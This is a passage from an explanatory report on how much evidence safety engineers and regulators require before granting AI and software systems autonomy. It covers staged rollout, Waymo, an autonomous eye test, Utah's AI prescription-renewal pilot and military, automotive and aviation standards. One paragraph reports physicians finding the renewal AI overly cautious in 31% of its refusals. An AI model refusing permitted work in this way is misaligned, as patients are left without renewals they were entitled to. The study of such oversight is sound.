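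Driverless cars fall between refunds and flight software. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the fleet's injury rate was no worse would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same 100 cars could drive in about two months.

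#### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have reviewed its design or seen similar systems work for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but the answer depends on how the engineers turn their knowledge into probabilities, and it is easy to choose probabilities that make the system look better than it is.

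Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this problem by asking for very little and assuming the worst about the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. An assessor states only how strongly she believes, before the test, that the failure rate is below some good value. Let *b* be the strength of that belief, *g* the good value and *p* the limit she wants to establish. The worst case that fits her statement is that the rate is exactly *g* if she is right and only just above *p* if she is wrong, since a bad system is hardest to expose when it is barely bad. After *n* clean cases, her confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

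*b*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*b*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For the refund agent, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Say the good value is 1 in 100,000.

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 32,700 |
| 70% | About 23,300 |
| 90% | About 8,300 |

A strong prior belief shortens the test from 30 days to just over eight. A belief of 50% doesn't shorten it at all.

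This is only a partial answer to Butler and Finelli. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that flight software fails at most once in ten billion hours would need about 95,000 years of running without failure to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. If she starts out 95% sure, she needs no test, which shows how much of her confidence comes from her initial belief. Starting at 90% might be defensible for an aircraft component with decades of similar predecessors. It is much harder to defend for a language-model agent, whose average success rate is a poor guide to how it fails and whose predecessors may have failed in other ways.

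### Releasing a system in stages

An organization that can't get all its evidence before release can collect some of it through a staged release, while the agent's mistakes can still do little harm. It expands the agent's autonomy or authority step by step as the evidence accumulates. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring because nobody can anticipate every risk.

The shop's plan might look like this.

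| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Decides every request, but its decisions have no effect | 30,000 cases with no serious error, and at most 2% ordinary errors | Not applicable |
| Approval of every action | Prepares each payment, which a clerk confirms | 10,000 more cases with no serious error, while clerks catch at least 90% of planted errors | One serious error |
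| Sampled review | Pays by itself, and a clerk reviews 100 decisions a day afterwards | 90 days with no serious error in the sample | One serious error, or 25 wrong decisions in a week's sample |
| Autonomy inside limits | Pays by itself within the domain and the daily cap, with a smaller sample | Not applicable | One serious error, or a payment that the cap blocks |

In parallel running, also called shadow mode, clerks settle every request as before, without seeing the agent's answer. Because their decisions are independent of the agent's, this stage gives better evidence than the next, when a clerk may simply agree with the agent's answer on the screen. But the agent's refusals never reach customers, so the shop can't learn how customers would respond to them.

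Sampling takes little work but is slow. At 100 decisions a day, the shop would need 300 days to review 30,000. If the agent began to make one serious error every day, a 10% sample would find the first after ten days on average, and the shop would need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of finding one. Ordinary errors show up much faster. At a 2% error rate, a week's sample of 700 contains about 14 wrong decisions, and by chance it would contain 25 or more only about one week in 200. If the error rate doubled, the sample would contain 25 or more in about three weeks out of four.

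The shop should set these thresholds before it has any results. By the third month, it will have seen the savings, and a manager who wants to keep them can find a reason to dismiss any particular error. The shop also needs to keep enough clerks to take the work back if it withdraws the system.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes transition rules of this kind for teams that delegate office work to AI. A task moves up through four levels of autonomy after three, five and then eight work cycles at successive levels, provided its error rate stays below a threshold and there are no critical errors. A critical error moves it down at once, and any member of the team can demote it without approval. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because it counteracts the pressure to delegate more. With two-week cycles, a task would take at least 32 weeks to reach the top level.

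Counting cycles is a weak substitute for counting cases, though. A team that completes 20 tasks of one kind in each cycle would promote the AI to the highest level after 320 tasks without an error, which is enough to support a claim of only about 1 error in 107 tasks. Bara describes the scheme's numbers as reasoned estimates that still need calibration, and hasn't tested the scheme in the field.

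### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, spent years testing with a person at the wheel. In 2017 it began driving on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public there. It has since expanded city by city, and it carried paying passengers on ordinary streets for years before taking them on motorways. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public.

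Of the four prerequisites, only observability clearly holds. The cars record what their sensors detect, and remote staff can respond when a car requests help deciding how to proceed. But nobody can verify each manoeuvre before the car makes it or undo a collision. Restricting where and how fast the cars drive makes a severe crash less likely, but it doesn't rule out a death. Waymo's case for autonomy therefore rests on a fallback in which the car stops somewhere safe, and on a measured crash record.

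*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were very few such crashes. By September 2025, Waymo had reached 127 million miles and reported a 91% reduction.

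The evidence on deaths is still thin. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, average American drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, so the difference between a fleet with no deaths and one with two could easily be due to chance. The cars' software also changed many times over those miles, so combining them assumes that each version was at least roughly as safe as the last.

Waymo's researchers carried out the comparison. Outsiders can check part of it, because companies must report crashes to American regulators, who publish the reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. In both comparisons, the human figures are less reliable, because people don't report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

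A system with a good crash record can also have a specific dangerous fault. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Schools had reported the problem, which had not shown up in average injury rates.

In one example of withdrawal, California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A regulator that relies on a company's recordings can't apply its threshold unless it sees them.

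### An autonomous eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but many people with diabetes don't see an eye specialist every year. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. It either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

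*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten ordinary clinics. Staff with no experience of photographing retinas took the pictures after a few hours' training. The developers had frozen the software beforehand. Specialists at an outside reading centre judged each patient's eyes from more detailed images. The trial produced usable results for 819 people.

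| | IDx-DR referred the patient | IDx-DR found nothing to refer |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| No more than mild disease (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The system therefore referred 87.4% of the people it should have and cleared 89.5% of the rest. After adjusting for how they recruited patients, the researchers put the two figures at 87.2% and 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The confidence interval for the first figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could still be below the 85% target.

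Missing one case in eight is far more often than 1 in 10,000, but it can still be acceptable because the task is so favourable in other respects. The system can give only two results and cannot start a treatment, which limits the harm any one error can do. A specialist checks every referral, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit. Nobody checks the patients it clears, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and another test a year later gives a second chance to find it. A patient whose disease is missed could still permanently lose some sight because of the delay.

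The trial was also the right size for its claim, since a few hundred patients are enough to measure error rates of around 10%. Because the software was frozen, the results applied to the product the FDA authorised. No long staged release followed, because the trial had served the same purpose. Michael Abràmoff had founded the company that developed the system, and the company paid for the trial, so the outside reading centre was an important safeguard.

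### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. State and federal law don't normally allow this. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system compares the label with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the treatment or prescribe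 controlled substances. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

The agreement then reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician still reviews every renewal, but only after it has reached the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

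If the first 250 patients had no serious errors, the rule of three would support a claim that the serious error rate is below 1 in 83. If all 1,250 patients had none, it would support a limit of about 1 in 417. The first phase averages little more than one patient for each of the 192 permitted medicines. These include vitamin D, which is unlikely to hurt anyone, and blood thinners, where a wrong renewal could contribute to serious bleeding.

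Press accounts describe different rules. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be a much stronger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than reviewing every renewal.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but its list of benchmarks has no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the system must show consistent safety before the second phase begins, and that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Without pass marks, the state will have to decide what counts as consistent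 after seeing the results.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This measure favors the system because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Physicians thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

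Doctronic's own physicians did the review, though the state has since started an independent one. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so readers can't calculate what error rate the results support. If 3% of renewals need more information, a 10% sample would miss 27 of every 30 of those renewals.

The prerequisites were partly met. Doctronic logs every decision and reports to the state each month, which gives overseers a good view of the system. Software can verify the patient's identity and prescription, but it relies on her answers about symptoms. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to her existing health record, which would provide a more independent check. A pharmacy can cancel a renewal before she collects it, but nobody can undo a harmful reaction. The limits on medicines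 and duration rule out some of the worst outcomes but do not cap the harm to one patient.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified it of a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

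The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking that the pilot be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable answer for the first phase if the physicians are reading carefully, but it doesn't apply to the later phases.

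The pilot has moved more slowly than you might expect from its patient counts. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The state also dropped two medicines from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

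That month Utah began another pilot, in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 patients afterwards. After that, they review at least 10% each month. This is less initial review than Doctronic's agreement requires, but the medicines are much less dangerous. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and the board will choose a physician to oversee the reviews. Two other companies with new pilots need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

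## How safety standards set the evidence required

Utah's regulators will decide whether Doctronic's renewals are safe enough after they have seen the results. Safety engineers usually decide much earlier how much evidence they need. They demand more analysis and testing when the software will have more control or a failure could be more severe.

These schemes generally leave out how likely the software is to fail. A manufacturer can estimate how often a pump breaks by counting failures among thousands of identical pumps. Software fails when it meets a case its developers got wrong, not because it wears out, and one program's failure record is little help in predicting another's. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, therefore bases its software requirements on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has.

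### Control and severity in MIL-STD-882E

American military programmes use the standard for weapons, vehicles and other equipment. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a robot arm that might strike a technician, and place the possible outcome, including any damage to the environment, in one of four severity classes.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
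| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one day's work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

They then judge how much control the software has over the hazard. They combine this control category with the severity class to get a criticality index from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none.

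| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the equipment, with no chance of safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
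| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls the equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software is semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if there is time to detect a failure and intervene safely. A car's steering software is semi-autonomous if a separate monitor can cut the power to a faulty motor in time, but autonomous if the car relies on a driver who would react too late.

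This difference changes the index only for critical hazards. If a failure could kill someone, both kinds of software get an index of 1. To change the index from 1 to 2, engineers have to add independent backups and make the software wait for a person or another system to complete each command.

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the developers must do. An index of 4 requires tests aimed specifically at safety. At 3, the tests must go deeper, and developers must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. At 2, they must also analyse the detailed design, and at 1, the code.

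Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), developers who complete the tasks use the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard. If they don't complete them, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high for an index of 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 or low for 4. The standard still allows a poorly tested system, but somebody must take responsibility for choosing it. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, and a representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

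Applying the standard to the refund agent shows how much a limit can change the evidence required, although the standard isn't meant for online shops. With instant payments and no daily cap, a runaway fault could cost $10.8 million before anyone stopped it. That would be a catastrophic loss with no time to intervene, so the index is 1. The $80,000 cap makes the loss negligible on the military's scale and raises the index to 4.

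The code that enforces the cap would still need close analysis, because the Department of Defense treats anything that protects against a catastrophic hazard as safety-critical. But it is a few lines of ordinary code, which is far easier to analyse than a language model. The shop would also have to adapt the scale, since $80,000 could ruin a small business and none of the classes covers sending a customer's address to a stranger. The standard allows such changes if the relevant authority approves them.

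### Applying the military standard to trained models

The most demanding tasks are hard to complete for machine learning. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) examines how US Navy engineers could apply the standard to trained models. For an index of 1, engineers normally test whether each condition in the code can change a decision. That works for a program full of "if" statements, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that completing all the tasks would probably be impossible for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe.

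They recommend giving such functions less control. In their invented example, two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivering either package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. A trained image-recognition model guides each robot over the last stretch. If the model alone identifies the recipient, the index is 1. If a soldier also had to confirm the recipient's identity and the package had its own coded lock, the model might qualify for the third category and an index of 2. An index of 2 doesn't require analysis of the code.

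An index of 2 still requires analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what such analysis would mean when even a network's developers have a limited understanding of how it works.

The standard's control categories have not been updated to address this problem. A trade catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a minor update of the 2012 text, as the current edition. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, report that a 2024 review found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare a new revision if defence officials approved it.

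### How car engineers use exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, also starts with severity but replaces the control category with two other scores:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare driving situations, to E4, for situations that arise on almost every journey.
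- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

In the standard's table, a hazard whose three numbers add up to 10 gets the strictest rating, D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that suddenly turns the steering wheel at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A fault that makes the wheel slightly heavy while parking might score 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

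Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. As in the military standard, nobody has to guess the software's failure rate.

Controllability resembles the military's control category, but it describes the people on the road instead of the software. Suppose 95% of drivers could brake in time after a certain fault, which gives a score of C2. If the carmaker sells the same vehicle as a driverless taxi, nobody is there to brake, so the score becomes C3 and the rating rises by one letter, although the software hasn't changed. This seems right, because the software's developers had relied on the driver as a safeguard.

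### Which AI techniques existing methods can handle

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, contains very little about AI. Its 2010 edition rates techniques for each of four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. It gives no recommendation on "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at level 1 and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Developers who use it at those levels have to justify the choice to their assessor. The entry covers software that diagnoses and corrects faults, so it doesn't settle whether a neural network may be used to detect pedestrians, for example. Some other international standards forbid AI outright, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards.

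ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau reissued, gives a fuller scheme. Its first step is to determine how close the AI is to a safety function, which keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. The factory examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can make automated decisions using it | A network stops a press when it detects a hand |
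| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the press's brake |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes code for the automatic stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An AI scheduler changes how often the automatic stop has to act |
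| D | Isolated, so it cannot affect the safety function | An AI program counts finished parts on a separate computer |

The scheme then puts the technology in one of three classes. In class I, developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety. In class III, the standards aren't enough and developers can't identify such methods.

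| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing principles plus extra requirements | No adequate method known in 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing principles | Apply existing principles | Apply existing principles |

The technology may keep learning during use only at level D. At every other level, it has to stop learning before release.

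Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III.

The finding for class III follows from the definition of the class and is not a separate ban on certain technologies, since the class consists of technologies for which nobody knows an adequate method. Deciding which class a technology belongs in is difficult, and two competent assessors could disagree. A language model that accepts any text a customer types would be hard to place anywhere but class III today.

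The shop can avoid that dispute by keeping the agent out of its safety functions. If ordinary code enforces the daily cap, and the agent can neither change the cap nor overload the software that checks it, the shop has a good case for level D. If the agent could make the check fail by sending too many requests, the agent is at level C, and the shop has no recognised method for assuring it.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform developers but not set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as requirements for developers to use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all kinds of AI, with particular detail on machine learning. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026,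 according to a listing by Serbia's standards institute.

### Levels of authority in aviation

EASA classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the system and its user.

| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full |
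| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

At level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every action. At level 3A, the user can override the system only when safety or security requires it. For example, one person might supervise a fleet of drones and end a flight after an alarm. The refund agent would no longer qualify as level 2 if the shop allowed instant payments, because a clerk can't stop them.

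A system takes the highest level that applies to any of its functions, and a developer who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one. EASA also tells developers to classify whole tasks instead of splitting them into small functions. The shop may still give the agent different permissions for looking up orders and for paying refunds, but under these rules the refunds would determine the agent's level.

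Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). EASA's 2024 guidance initially limits models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models that learn from unlabelled data to level D. Developers can often assign a lower level to a component that has backups, but EASA doesn't allow this for components in the part of a system that contains the AI.

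In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA explains how independent checks can replace some of this evidence. An AI tool may not need formal approval if someone fully verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output without such a check, the tool needs approval to a standard that depends on the risk.

The proposed third issue extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments on it until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation law. EASA planned to publish that proposal in 2026.

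### The AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

How much evidence the AI Act requires for a system depends mainly on what the system is used for. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing loan applications, and classes systems for those uses as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the systems are accurate enough.

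Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
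- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

An error in a narrow task can still cause serious harm. If a program files an asylum application under the wrong heading, the applicant may miss a deadline and lose the right to appeal, so the condition about significant risk matters as much as the list. That condition also makes the exemption harder to apply, because providers judge their own systems and have a commercial reason to find the risk small.

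The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), they cover both the exemption and agents. The duties start later than lawmakers originally planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

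Refunds for online purchases aren't on the list, so the shop's agent wouldn't be high-risk under the Act even if it paid them out unsupervised. The shop therefore can't use the Act in place of its own suitability test.

### Can a matrix misrank risks?

Besides its software table, MIL-STD-882E has a risk matrix, which combines a hazard's severity with its probability to give a rating of high, serious, medium or low. Many organisations use similar matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

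In one of his examples, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard is low if both numbers are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. A hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.14 and rates low. Another with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.065 but rates medium. If the two numbers always add up to 0.75, every hazard that rates low has a higher expected loss than every hazard that rates medium, so a manager deciding which to address first would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

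A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one whenever severe failures tend to be rare and mild ones common, which is true of many real systems. The military matrix has this weakness. It rates a $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million as serious, but a $900,000 loss with a probability of nine in 1,000 as only medium, even though the expected cost is $20 for the first and $8,100 for the second.

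Engineers can reasonably reply that expected loss is the wrong measure, because a catastrophe deserves more attention than its average loss suggests. That reply defends the military matrix in this case, but it doesn't justify such broad categories. The "remote" category runs from about one in a million to one in 1,000, so two fatal hazards can get the same rating even if one is hundreds of times more likely. When measured probabilities are available, the Department of Defense prefers them to verbal categories, but this helps only if people use the numbers to compare risks within a category.

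A second reply is that the software table allocates work rather than estimating risk, and the standard explicitly warns against reading it as a risk assessment. This is a good answer unless the developers fail to do the work, in which case the standard turns the index into a risk rating and Cox's criticism applies to the software table too.

### Does more rigour mean fewer failures?

For equipment in continuous use, IEC 61508 associates its strictest level with fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Developers who follow every step for that level have shown that they worked carefully, but they haven't measured the failure rate, and testing can't establish a rate that low.

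Some evidence suggests that extra rigour achieves less than people expect. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report from the US National Research Council, cites an analysis of military transport aircraft software that developers had already approved under the aviation software standard. The analysts found no discernible difference in serious faults between software at level A and software at level B, even though level A requires more testing of the code. The analysis covered only one aircraft, but the standard's critics have had few studies to draw on because manufacturers rarely publish their fault records.

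Defenders of these methods point to aviation's record. The computer scientist John Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had not blamed any fatal airliner crash on software, though there had been some worrying incidents. Defenders also don't claim to measure a failure rate. EASA notes that aviation safety assessments don't quantify software reliability and instead rely on careful development to keep errors acceptably rare. Careful development could give an assessor more confidence in the software before testing, but she would still have to justify that confidence.

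This record may depend more on classifying the severity of failures correctly than on rigour. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a false sensor reading. The software worked as specified, but Boeing had rated its unwanted activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a false reading would set off.

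A shop could make the same mistake by assuming that its clerk will catch a bad refund. It would then give the agent a lower rating and collect less evidence, and careful work at that lower level wouldn't reveal the error.

### Safety arguments instead of tables

A table lists the tasks developers should do, but not the reasons those tasks are enough for their particular system. Researchers at the University of York have developed two methods that require developers to give those reasons. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from 2021, covers a trained component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), from 2022, covers the whole system around it.

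Both produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and supports each of those with evidence. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look for a claim that fails.

AMLAS has six stages, and the motorway car shows how they connect.

1. Developers define the component's role. The network has to find stationary vehicles ahead of the car.
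2. They turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model. At 100 km/h the car needs 105 m to stop, so it must detect a lorry at least that far away. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 50-degree view, a lorry 2.5 m wide at that distance spans about 52 pixels. The network must therefore recognise lorries that small.
3. They show that the data suit those requirements, for instance by including enough distant lorries in rain and at dusk.
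4. They justify how they built and trained the model.
5. They verify it on data that played no part in its development.
6. They show that it still meets its requirements once they have installed it in the car, and that the car can cope when the model is wrong.

If the network misses lorries narrower than 60 pixels, the developers can trace this to the stopping distance and lower the car's maximum speed. An overall accuracy of 99% wouldn't have revealed the problem, because most lorries in the test images may have been close to the car.

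SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating conditions, look for hazardous scenarios, and work out how the system can operate safely in them. They then set safety requirements, justify the design, deal with hazardous failures, plan for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. SACE covers more of a suitability decision than AMLAS, because a network that meets its requirements can still be part of an unsafe car.

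The flexibility of a safety case is also its main weakness, since people who want a system approved can write a persuasive argument for it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Developers therefore need somebody independent to challenge the argument. A table of required evidence leaves less room for persuasion, so it makes sense to set the minimum evidence with a table and use a safety case to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

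### Perrow's grid

These methods mostly assume that enough evidence can make a system acceptable. The sociologist Charles Perrow rejected that assumption in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
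|---|---|---|
| Simple, predictable interactions | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, mines | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

Interactions are complex when small failures can combine in unexpected ways that operators can't quickly understand. Coupling is tight when one step follows another with little delay or spare capacity, so a problem spreads before anyone can stop it.

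Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have serious accidents, however well people run them. Complex systems need operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow fixed procedures immediately. He thought no organisation could do both, and that extra safety devices often made matters worse by adding parts that could interact.

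In judging whether to use a technology, Perrow considered its place on the grid, how many people an accident could harm, and what the alternatives would cost. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and to restrict genetic engineering and some shipping. He wanted to keep and improve aviation and chemical plants, even though they are in the same corner of the grid as nuclear plants.

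The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow had defined complexity and coupling too vaguely for anyone to measure them, and that Perrow's theory explained only a few accidents. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very good safety records. They credited constant training, backup staff and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Their findings weaken Perrow's claim that complex, tightly coupled organisations can't be this safe, but don't show that an ordinary company could match them.

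Engineers can also change a system's position on the grid by redesigning it. Knight Capital's router was complex, because an old function and a reused setting interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. It was also tightly coupled, because each order reached the market immediately. The refund agent is probably just as hard to predict, but a four-hour hold on its payments gives the shop time to find an unexpected error before the money leaves.

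## Tests proposed for AI agents, and how they combine the criteria

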